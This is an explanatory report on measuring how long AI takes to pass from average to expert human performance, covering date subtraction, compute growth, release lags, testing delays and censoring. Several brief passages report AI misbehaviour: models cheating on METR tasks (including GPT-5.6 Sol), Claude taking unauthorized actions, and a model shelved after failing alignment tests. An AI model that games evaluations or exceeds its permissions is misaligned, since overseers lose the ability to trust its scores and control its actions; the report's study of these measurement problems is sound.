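# Measuring how long AI takes to pass from average to expert human skill: errors from release lags, human baselines and compute estimates

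## What a crossing time is and the two ways to obtain it

A crossing time is the calendar time that artificial intelligence (AI) takes to go from average human performance at a task to expert performance. The task can be anything on which people and machines can take the same test, such as a board game, an exam or sorting photographs. Crossing times vary widely. Computer chess took about half a century to go from beginner's play to better than the world's top player, while image recognition took three years to go from the level of a casual human labeller to that of a practised one.

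Forecasters want these figures because they help show how much warning people will get. If AI moves through the human range slowly, workers and governments will see ordinary competence years before they see mastery. In his slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Tom Davidson, who studied the question for the funder Open Philanthropy, makes a similar point about the whole economy, that a faster passage leaves less time for research on risky systems and brings fewer warning shots. But the published figures depend on uncertain inputs. Researchers have to decide who counts as average, use dates that may be wrong by years, or estimate computing that companies often don't disclose.

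### Two marks on a rising curve

If ordinary adults get 40 questions right on a 100-question test and specialists get 80, a graph of test scores over time can show these two levels as horizontal lines. The score of 40 is the lower mark, which stands for an average human, and the score of 80 is the upper mark, which stands for an expert. Each mark needs a human baseline, which is a measured or estimated human score on the same test.

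A plot of the best score any AI system has reached to date never falls, and it steps up each time a system sets a new record. For example, one system might score 43 in March 2022, the first score above the lower mark, and another might score 81 in September 2024, the first above the upper mark. Those two months are the crossing dates, and the crossing time is the 30 months between them.

### Subtracting one date from the other

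The direct way to obtain a crossing time is to do that subtraction. AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, did this for a series of tasks in which machines had caught up with people.

| Task | Lower mark reached | Upper mark reached | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet image classification | 2012 (untrained human) | 2015 (trained human) | 3 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 (beginner) | 2018 (high professional) | about 20 years |
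| Go | before 1987 (beginner) | 2017 (superhuman) | more than 30 years |
| English draughts | about 1956, before 1961 (beginner) | 1994 (close to the best player) | about 38 years, at least 33 |
| Chess | 1957 at the latest (beginner) | 2006 (superhuman) | about 49 years |

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a system gets five guesses at what each one shows. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the task, and their median error rate was 19%. AlexNet, a neural network, beat that in 2012 with 15.3%. The upper mark for human performance was one practised labeller's error rate of 5.1%, which another neural network, ResNet, beat in 2015 with 4.5%.

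AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) sets the end date at 2006, using Elo ratings, which rank players by their results against one another. That year the program Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902, against 2851 for Garry Kasparov, the highest human rating at the time. Most people would probably pick 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion. The paper rejects that date because winning one match does not make a program the stronger player overall. Ending in 1997 would have cut the crossing time from 49 years to 40.

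The evidence for the start of the chess crossing is much weaker. The date comes from a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which has no apparent source and shows a machine at around 800 Elo in 1957. Another unsourced diagram puts a machine above 1000 Elo in about 1950. AI Impacts used the later date, partly because Moravec seemed more reliable and partly so that any error would make the human range look narrower.

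Most of these lower marks are also below the level of an average player. In chess, a beginner is at about 800 Elo, an average player at 1500 and a professional at 2200, so the climb from 800 to the top of the human ratings is much longer than the climb from average to professional. The choice of marks can change the crossing time even on a single test. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that took its question from AI Impacts, treats the 5.1% error rate on ImageNet as average human performance, whereas AI Impacts treats it as trained performance. The project sets the beginner's mark at roughly twice that error rate and the superhuman mark at half of it. With these marks, AI reached beginner level in 2013, average level in 2015 and superhuman level in 2017, so each step took two years.

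Several of the dates in the table are only bounds. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about early programs, which had no ratings because they rarely played in human tournaments. The guesses suggest that Go programs were better than human beginners by 1987, but they could have reached that level at any time after the first Go program appeared in 1968. The crossing time could therefore be anywhere from 30 to 49 years. The end date is more certain because AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. By October, a new version was beating the May version in 89 games out of 100.

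The crossing time for draughts is measured from February 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated his program on television. IBM's share price reportedly rose fifteen points when shareholders saw the demonstration. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) takes this as weak evidence that the program played at beginner level or better. The end date is also doubtful. The program Chinook became champion in 1994 after six draws with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. Chinook never beat Tinsley, so programs may not have become clearly better than the best human until later.

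*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) dates the lower mark for this strategy video game to 1998, the year it came out. The date is based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, whose impression was that a program able to beat a new player had been possible from the beginning. No program could have crossed before the game existed, so if the date is wrong, the true date is later and the crossing was shorter. The upper mark is a December 2018 win by DeepMind's AlphaStar over one strong professional, but that match was in StarCraft II, while the lower mark is for the original game. A broader comparison could use October 2019, when DeepMind said AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019).

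Errors can occur even in subtracting one date from the other. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, says that software for detecting this eye disease took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the dates are 1996 and 2016, which are twenty years apart. The software also didn't cross from average to expert in that time, since the first program was already nearly as good as the specialists.

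### Dividing computing power by its growth

The compute route uses no crossing dates and relies instead on the fact that AI models generally do better when their developers use more computing to train them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten and two OOMs are a factor of 100.

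Suppose a model at the lower mark took 10^24 FLOP to train and a model at the upper mark took 10^26. The compute width, W, is the number of OOMs between them, here 2. The compute growth rate, g, is the number of OOMs that leading developers add each year. If g is steady, training compute after T years is 10^(gT) times what it was at the start. The upper mark needs 10^W times the starting amount, so gT must equal W, and

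T = W / g.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.7, so g is 0.7 OOM per year and the crossing time is 2 / 0.7 = 2.9 years. As a check, compute is 5 times the starting amount after one year, 25 times after two and 125 times after three, so it reaches 100 times that amount shortly before the end of the third year.

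Davidson's slides apply the same division to the larger question of how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of economic tasks to all of them. In the median case, a gap of 3.5 OOMs divided by growth of 1.3 OOMs a year gives 2.7 years, or about three.

Those OOMs are not raw training compute, because better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same score with less of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. That is a gap of 0.7 OOM in raw compute, equal to a full year of growth at the current rate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives another example, in which the small model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a test of academic knowledge after the same amount of training compute.

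Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency from better software. If new methods make each operation worth ten old ones, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 10^26. Because the two factors multiply, their OOMs add, so the growth rate of effective compute is the growth rate of raw compute plus that of efficiency.

The width W and the growth rate g have to be in the same unit. If raw compute rises by 2 OOMs during a crossing, at 0.7 OOMs a year, the crossing takes about 2.9 years. If efficiency adds another 0.5 OOMs a year, effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year, which is also the rate in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*. Effective compute then rises by about 3.4 OOMs during the crossing, and dividing that by 1.2 gives the same crossing time. An analyst who instead divides the effective width of 3.4 by the raw growth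 rate of 0.7 gets 4.9 years, which is two years too long even though both numbers are correct.

The formula also assumes steady growth during the crossing. If growth varies, T is the time the yearly gains take to add up to W. For example, gains of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 OOM would cover a width of 2 OOM in three years. Davidson expects growth to depart much further from a steady rate if AI starts to do AI research. In the simulations behind *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, this feedback shortens the passage from 20% to 100% of tasks by a factor of about 2.5.

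Unlike subtraction, the compute route works before any system has reached the upper mark. But it is of little use for the older games. Programs like Chinook and Rybka owed their strength mostly to hand-written rules and fast search during play, so they have no training compute worth measuring.

### Random or biased, fixed or proportional

Both routes produce errors, and an error's effect on the result depends on its kind. The JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part of the error that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements, and random error as the part that varies unpredictably. Random error is generally assumed to average zero over many repeats. The JCGM defines bias as an estimate of the systematic error, but in ordinary use the word means the systematic error itself.

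Averaging reduces random error but not bias. Suppose an analyst measures crossing times for 25 tasks, each with an independent random error of typically two years. The error in the average is then about 2 / √25, or 0.4 years. But if all 25 figures are two years too short, the average is also two years too short.

The case studies contain both kinds of error. A wrong year in an encyclopedia article about draughts could make the result too high or too low. The starting dates for chess and Go, and the 1961 limit for draughts, are the latest that the evidence allows. The true crossings can have started earlier but not later, so an average of 49, 30 and 33 years would probably be too low. Adding more games with the same kind of starting date wouldn't fix this.

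Some errors stay the same size however large the quantity being measured, so they matter more when that quantity is small. Teaching notes from Ankara University give the example of a 1-gram weighing error, which is 20% of a 5-gram sample but only 2% of a 50-gram one. Similarly, a six-month error in a date changes a one-year crossing by half, the three-year ImageNet crossing by a sixth, and the chess crossing by only about 1%.

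The compute route is more prone to proportional errors. Overestimating W by 20% makes T 20% too long, however long the crossing takes. Overestimating g by 20% makes T about 17% too short, because g is in the denominator. For a one-year crossing, a 20% error in T is less than two and a half months, much smaller than a six-month error in a date. The two errors are equal for a crossing of two and a half years. For a 49-year crossing, the 20% error is almost ten years.

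## The several dates of one model: trained, used internally, released, tested

Two analysts may agree on which model first passed a mark and still date the crossing half a year apart, without either making a mistake, because one uses the end of training and the other the public release. This problem rarely arose with the game programs, which people date by their matches. But companies build today's language models in stages and often try them on their own staff and selected outsiders before selling them.

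### Seven dates for one model

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. In post-training, the developer turns the result into a usable assistant, for instance by rewarding good answers. Each stage has its own end date, and a model can gain five more dates as people start to use and test it.

Claude Mythos Preview, from the AI company Anthropic, is a useful example because its dates are spread out. Most of them come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety. The date of the independent test comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

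| Date | What happens | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | The model finishes learning from its main body of text | presumably before 24 February 2026 |
| End of all training | The developer stops changing the model | between 24 February and 7 April 2026 |
| First internal use | Employees start working with it | 24 February 2026 |
| Announcement of scores | The developer publishes test results | 7 April 2026 |
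| Limited release | Selected outside organisations get access | 7 April 2026 |
| General release | Anyone can use it | none by late June 2026 |
| Independent test | An outside group publishes a score | 8 May 2026 |

The dates don't have to come in this order. Anthropic saved several versions of the model, called snapshots, during training, and employees started with an early one. Most of the scores in the card come from the final snapshot, so training ended during the six weeks between the first internal use and the card. The release lag runs from the end of all training to general release, so it is different from those six weeks, which people often quote as the lag.

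Researchers who track AI progress mostly use release dates, which are easy to look up. Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,700 models with one "publication date" for each, which can be the date of publication, announcement or release. If Epoch knows only the month, it enters the 15th, and if it knows only the year, it enters 1 July. The first rule can make a date about two weeks too early or too late, and the second can make it six months too early or too late. But using the release date in place of the end of training always gives a date that is too late.

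Epoch AI studied how long developers keep using a chip design for the largest training runs. The median for recent designs was 3.9 years, counted from the chip's release to the publication of the last leading model trained on it. Epoch AI calls such figures weak upper bounds, because weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the announcement.

Even a release date can be ambiguous. OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024. The full version reached ChatGPT users on 5 December, and developers could first build it into their own software on 17 December. Epoch AI uses the 17 December date in the table for its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Someone asking when the public could first use a model of this kind would pick the September date, three months earlier. METR also places each model on its graph at its public release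 date, no matter how much later it was tested.

### How long finished models wait

GPT-4 is the usual example of a long wait before release. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, an essay on Redwood Research's blog, say that OpenAI finished pretraining the model about seven months before releasing it. Consistent with this, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, before the March 2023 release. But the seven months include post-training, so the release lag was shorter by an unknown amount.

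The figure for o1 is less reliable. Buck and Anders say OpenAI kept the model secret for 10 months, but a footnote explains that they count from November 2023, by which time something called "Q*" existed. Q* was reportedly a method for getting models to reason, not a finished model. The first firm evidence of a version that outsiders could test dates from 3 September 2024, when METR received o1-preview, nine days before its release. The release lag could therefore be anything from about a week to most of a year. Counting from Q* to the full version of o1 in December would give 13 months.

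A remark about Claude 3.5 Sonnet is just as hard to interpret. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, one in June 2024 and one in October. The lag between training and release was two to five months if Amodei meant the June version, and six to nine if he meant the October version. Either lag would be shorter if he meant only pretraining.

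Better evidence comes from the dates on which companies gave outside testers a version of a model. The list of testing timelines includes these dates for several models, mostly quoted from the developers' own reports. An AI model did much of the research for the list, and a person spot-checked and corrected it.

| Model | Testers had a version by | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | about 10 weeks |
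| o1-preview | 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 9 days |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |

These gaps also differ from release lags. The lag is shorter than the gap when testers get an unfinished version, as they often do, and longer if a company finishes a model and waits before showing it to anyone. The list also leaves out the many models whose developers disclosed no testing period. Still, the gaps after GPT-4o are all four weeks or less, which would be surprising if companies were still holding models back for half a year.

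### Shorter lags, then longer ones

Buck and Anders think competition explains the change. Companies now tend to release models fairly soon after they finish training and evaluating them, and OpenAI's lead has shrunk so much that it probably can't hold back a leading model for seven months. Buck's median guess is that working inside an AI company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The company staff Buck asked gave similar answers. That figure covers everything an employee might learn, including safety methods and company politics, so it isn't an estimate of the release lag.

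They also explain how the trend could reverse. A company whose AI was speeding up its research might pull well ahead of its rivals. With less pressure to release models, it could then keep its best ones for internal use.

Lags did lengthen in 2026, at least for some of the most capable models, but for other reasons. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, and gave it only to partners who would use it for defence. As of late June, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, four months had passed since the model's first internal use without a public release. The essay also lists government action as a cause, since US officials had restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 from public release and put export controls on another Anthropic model, Claude Fable.

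Fable's case is odd because the government restricted the model after its release. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that President Trump signed an executive order the week before Fable came out, asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. The administration then ordered Anthropic to restrict access to Fable, the first time it had done this to any company. Such a model has a general release date, but for a time afterwards the public can't use it and outside researchers may not be able to test it.

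The 30-day request could affect measurement more than any single case. Every gap in the table after GPT-4o is shorter than 30 days. If companies comply, and hand over a model only once it is nearly finished, the shortest possible release lag for a new model will be about a month. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests a similar minimum, describing at least 20 business days (about four weeks) as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks.

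Companies also began to delay models voluntarily. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some model work because its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. By the start of September, both companies were releasing models to selected partners first, slowing some releases and pausing others, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

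Later that month OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, but the model fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards in internal tests, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

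Then, on 30 November, Anthropic went from holding back individual models to pausing the general release of new advanced models, so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Eadicicco (2026) reported this in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, drawing on an essay by Amodei. In that essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development but rejects stopping it as infeasible and undesirable. So Anthropic may well keep training models that it doesn't release, which is how long lags between training and release arise.

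Two other measures in the essay affect different dates. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The model will exist later than planned, so the delay doesn't lengthen the release lag. If that model is the first above some mark, AI will actually have crossed the mark later. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. For such models, "first internal use" could mean two dates at least two weeks apart, depending on the use.

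The evidence for short lags mostly concerns different models from the evidence for long ones. Through early 2026, the models that companies released tended to come out within weeks of outside testing. The long waits are for models that their developers or the government considered dangerous. These are often the most capable models, the kind most likely to be first past an upper mark. The long waits also didn't require the runaway lead that Buck and Anders describe, since OpenAI paused work while a close rival was saying it saw no need to.

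Cancelled releases also distort any average of release lags. GPT-6.1 Astra has no release date, so the average has to leave it out, along with any model still awaiting release. An average taken during a pause like Anthropic's will therefore be too low, because the longest waits have not ended.

### Delays in some countries

A release date can also depend on where the user lives. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% and 15%. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 total delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law.

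These delays have little effect on crossing dates, which depend on the first system to reach a mark. The UK never had to wait for the model ranked highest at the time. The EU waited once, 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus web app, but European developers could use the model through Anthropic's programming interface from the same day as Americans, so researchers there could have tested it immediately. An analyst dating when ordinary Europeans could use a model that good would have to add the 71 days.

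GovAI found that regional delays became less common over time, with none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. By then, the larger obstacle was that some models were available only to selected organisations. US export controls required Anthropic to withdraw both Fable and the version of Mythos that its partners were using.

### Scores that come late or not at all

The testing delay, from a model's release or first availability to testers until someone publishes its score, varies even more. METR measures models by their time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs for it, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR also logs when it added each score. The following delays come from comparing that log with release dates, mostly from Epoch AI and the list of testing timelines.

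| Model | Public release | METR score added | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 day |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | late December 2024 | 27 June 2025 | about 6 months |

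Early access explains some of the short delays. METR spent three weeks on o3 and the smaller o4-mini before their release, so it could publish on the day they came out. GPT-5's score is logged one day before the model's release, but METR had received its first version of the model on 10 July, 27 days before the score went up. The delay is therefore minus one day if counted from release and 27 days if counted from METR's first access.

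METR says an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. The evaluators first give the model suitable tools and adjust the set-up on a small group of tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory these runs take a day, but the software often breaks and some tasks need repairs. Finally, people check suspicious runs for cheating, where a model gets the score without doing the task as intended.

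The delay between a model's release and its published score varies enough to change the order of events. Google released Gemini 3 Pro six days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, yet METR added Gemini's score 46 days after Claude's. Dating the models by their published scores would put Claude first. Dating them by release avoids this error, and a late score then only delays when people learn of a crossing.

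Some models never get a score. METR has limited capacity and doesn't promise to test every leading model. Its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. If one of them was the first to pass some threshold, the threshold will seem to have been passed later, when the next tested model came out.

A test can also be too easy for a model. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. If the upper mark were, say, 40 hours, this test could not reliably date when a model crossed it, however promptly METR published. Metavert also reports, in a passage about GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, that METR could not give a robust figure for that model in June 2026.

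### Tests that appear after the mark has gone by

Sometimes nobody could have measured a crossing when it happened because the test did not exist yet. When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, o1, released the year before, could already handle tasks of about 40 minutes, so AI had already passed every lower mark.

Researchers can often recover such a date by running old models on the new test. METR did this for models going back to 2019, so the oldest got their scores about six years late. Because the graph uses release dates, a crossing from 2020 would still appear in 2020.

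But old models become harder to test. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models that had old ones. Some of the others were no longer available to the public, and the oldest, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools (METR, 2026). If the first model to pass a mark is no longer available, testing the earliest one that is gives only the latest possible date for when the mark was passed, much like the starting dates for chess and Go.

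Epoch AI ran into a similar difficulty when it extended its Capabilities Index back to December 2021. It advises caution with the estimates for models from before 2023, which are highly uncertain. Late tests tend to cause the most error in the date when AI reached average human skill, since AI passes that level before expert skill.

### The two models called o3

A score and a release date can also belong to different models with the same name. The clearest case is OpenAI's o3, which was tested twice on ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 requires working out a rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case. Earlier models did badly on it, with GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024.

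OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, months before releasing it, and ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI test, published the model's scores the same day. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 solved 75.7% of 100 semi-private puzzles, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing per puzzle. The larger run cost an estimated $4,560 per puzzle, compared with $26 for the smaller one.

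The public got a model called o3 on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives its results on the same set of puzzles. It scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium it returned only 93 of the 100 answers, and the testers counted the other seven as wrong. At the high setting it answered only 37 puzzles and got 82% of those right. The testers warned against using that figure, because the answers that came back first were more often correct.

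OpenAI confirmed that the preview and the released o3 were different models. The released o3 could take images as input, which the preview could not, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It also had less compute available for each answer. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the test's public training puzzles. It did not train the released model directly on them, though that model had probably been exposed to some indirectly. ARC Prize did not work out how much each difference contributed, so the drop from 76% to 53% cannot be attributed to any one of them.

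Suppose an analyst sets the upper mark at 70%, leaving aside what people score on the test. The best AI system known to exist, the o3 preview, passed that mark in December 2024 with a score of 76%. The best system the public could use had not passed it by late April 2025, when the released o3 at its medium setting was the strongest publicly available model that ARC Prize had tested. Either system is a reasonable choice for dating the crossing, but their scores and dates must be kept separate. Combining the preview's score with the April release date would put the crossing in April 2025, which is four months too late for the preview and wrong for the released model, which never reached 70% in a complete run.

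Evaluators have tested early versions of other models too. METR's score for Mythos Preview is for an early version, and before GPT-4.5's release METR had seven days of access to an earlier version. In most such cases the released model has no score on the same test, so nobody can tell whether the two versions differ as much as the two versions of o3 did.

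## How late dates and gaps between models change the measured time

A crossing time is the difference between two dates, so an error that shifts both dates equally doesn't change it. If every model came out exactly six months after its training ended, release dates would put both crossings six months late, but the time between them would still be right. The measured time is wrong when the delay differs between the average and expert crossings.

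### The difference between two lags

Let T be the true crossing time, from the end of training of the first model above the lower mark to the end of training of the first model above the upper mark. Let L₁ and L₂ be the release lags of those two models. An analyst who subtracts release dates gets

measured time = T + (L₂ − L₁).

Suppose the first model finished training on 1 January 2023 and was released seven months later, on 1 August, while the second finished on 1 January 2025 and was released two months later, on 1 March. The release dates are 19 months apart, although the crossing took 24 months. If the lags were swapped, the same crossing would appear to take 29 months.

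The error is five months however long the crossing takes. A crossing that took four months would be measured as minus one month, because the better model would reach the public first. The same equation works when analysts date crossings by published scores, as long as L₁ and L₂ include the testing delay.

Companies rarely disclose when training ended, so analysts usually can't correct for each lag. If lags vary at random around a fixed average, with a standard deviation of two months, the errors at the two marks combine to 2 × √2, or about 2.8 months. Averaging over many tasks would reduce that error, but not the error from lags that are getting shorter across the industry.

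Fitting a line through many models also reduces the effect of dating errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, fits such a line and estimates that the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Adding three months to every date would move this line sideways without changing its slope, and one badly dated model affects the line much less than it would affect the difference between two dates. The paper also notes that errors in the horizons are highly correlated between models, so the slope is more reliable than any single model's horizon.

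### Lags that keep growing or shrinking

Now suppose the lag changes steadily, by λ years for each year that passes between the ends of training. A shrinking lag has a negative λ. Over a crossing of T years the lag changes by λT, so

measured time = T + λT = T(1 + λ).

If lags fall from seven months to one over three years, they shrink by two months a year, so λ is −1/6 and 1 + λ is 5/6. A three-year crossing then seems to take two and a half years. This error is proportional to the length of the crossing, unlike the fixed five-month error above.

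A changing lag also distorts the compute route by changing the measured growth rate. Training compute rises by gT OOMs in T years, but release dates spread that rise over T(1 + λ) years, so the measured growth rate is g / (1 + λ). The compute width doesn't change, because it depends on the models' compute, not their dates.

In the earlier example, the width is 2 OOMs and true growth is 0.7 OOM a year, so the crossing takes 2.86 years. If 1 + λ is 5/6, growth measured from release dates is 0.84 OOM a year, and dividing 2 by 0.84 gives 2.38 years. Subtracting the release dates gives the same figure, which is nearly six months too short. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence that either is right, unless the growth rate comes from training dates.

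Shrinking lags can make progress look faster than it is, but only temporarily, since a lag can't fall below zero. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after. For shrinking lags alone to make a steady 8 points a year look like 15, 1 + λ would have to be 8/15, so lags would have to shrink by 5.6 months a year. A seven-month lag would reach zero after 15 months of training progress, which would be released over eight months, from April to December 2024. The measured pace would then drop back to 8 points a year.

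It did not drop back. The top score in Epoch AI's table rose from 142.7 for o1 in December 2024 to 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, almost 14 points a year. A slower fall in lags could have had a weaker effect that lasted longer. If seven months of lag disappeared gradually over the two years after April 2024, 24 months of releases would cover 31 months of training, and a measured 15 points a year would really be about 11.6. That is still well above 8, so most of the speed-up must have another cause.

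Lengthening lags, like those of late 2026, make a crossing seem longer than it was. If lags grow from one month to seven over a year, λ is 0.5, and a one-year crossing seems to take 18 months.

### When several companies could pass the mark

The analysis so far has assumed that the first model to pass the mark was also the first to be released. With several developers, the observed crossing date is the earliest release date of any model above the mark, even if another such model finished training earlier.

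Suppose one company finishes a model above the mark on 1 January and holds it for seven months. A rival finishes its own on 1 April and releases it on 1 May. The public sees AI pass the mark on 1 May, so the recorded date is four months late instead of seven. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of openly downloadable models, applies this reasoning to R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The release of R1 in January 2025 shortened any delay that a single US developer could cause by withholding a model.

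Competition can therefore shorten a measured crossing even if no company changes its habits. A company far ahead of its rivals at the lower mark can hold a model for months before anyone else matches it, but if rivals are close behind at the upper mark, one of them will soon release an equally good one. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index suggests how much shorter leads have become. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. The 17 models that have led since then, up to June 2026, did so for a median of about seven weeks.

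These leads also show how long the public would wait for an equally good model if a company never released its own. If OpenAI had never released GPT-4 and nothing else had changed, the wait would have been almost a year. For a typical later leader, it would have been about seven weeks. An unreleased model makes the measured crossing too long if it would have been the first to reach the upper mark, and too short if it would have been the first to reach the lower one.

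If every company keeps its best models internal, those models may never have a public release date. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. One participant thought companies would keep the large model and use it to train cheaper ones for sale. The public score and release date would then belong to a weaker model.

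A model can have visible effects even when the public can't use it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners. A spike like this can suggest that AI has passed some level of skill, but it doesn't show what score the model would get on a test.

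Better records would fix part of the problem. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends logging four dates for each model: when it is announced, when hosted access starts, when its weights (the numbers that let others run it) are released, and when a given kind of user can deploy it. The last two can be far apart. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing it, but recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Even a complete log would leave the release lag unknown, because none of the four dates is the end of training.

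### Crossings that have not finished

An average of crossing times usually leaves out tasks on which AI has yet to reach the upper mark. Suppose AI passed the lower mark on five tasks at the start of 2022, and the true crossing times are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10 years. At the end of 2026, an analyst would see only the first three crossings and get an average of 2 years, while the true average for all five tasks is 4.4 years.

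Epidemiologists call this right truncation. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from early 2020, when people who took longest to develop COVID-19 symptoms were often still missing from the data. The estimated average time from infection to symptoms was 3.49 days before correction and 4.69 days after. With AI, the analyst usually knows which tasks are unfinished and can keep them in the data as "at least five years". Standard survival-analysis methods, such as the Kaplan–Meier estimate, can then use them.

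### Passing a mark between two models

Even if the analyst knew exactly when every model finished training, the crossing dates could still be uncertain. Suppose the mark is 40, one model scores 35 in March, and the next record is 50 in July. If AI's underlying ability was rising steadily, it passed 40 at some point between March and July, but the analyst can't tell exactly when without a model from that moment.

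An event is interval-censored when we know only that it fell between two dates. This is common in medicine, where an infection can occur at any time between a patient's last negative test and first positive one. *How Should We Best Estimate the Mean Recency Duration*, a paper on HIV testing, uses the midpoint between those tests as the infection date. According to the paper, the average error should be small because the tests were 83 days apart on average and never more than 120. Charniga and colleagues advise against treating midpoints as observed dates, because this can bias the results.

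For a crossing time, both ends are uncertain. Let a be the gap between the last model below the lower mark and the first above it, and let b be the same gap at the upper mark. Assume that AI was equally likely to pass the mark at any time within each gap. The date of the first model above the lower mark is then late by a/2 on average, and the date at the upper mark is late by b/2. The best estimate of the true time is

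measured time + (a − b)/2.

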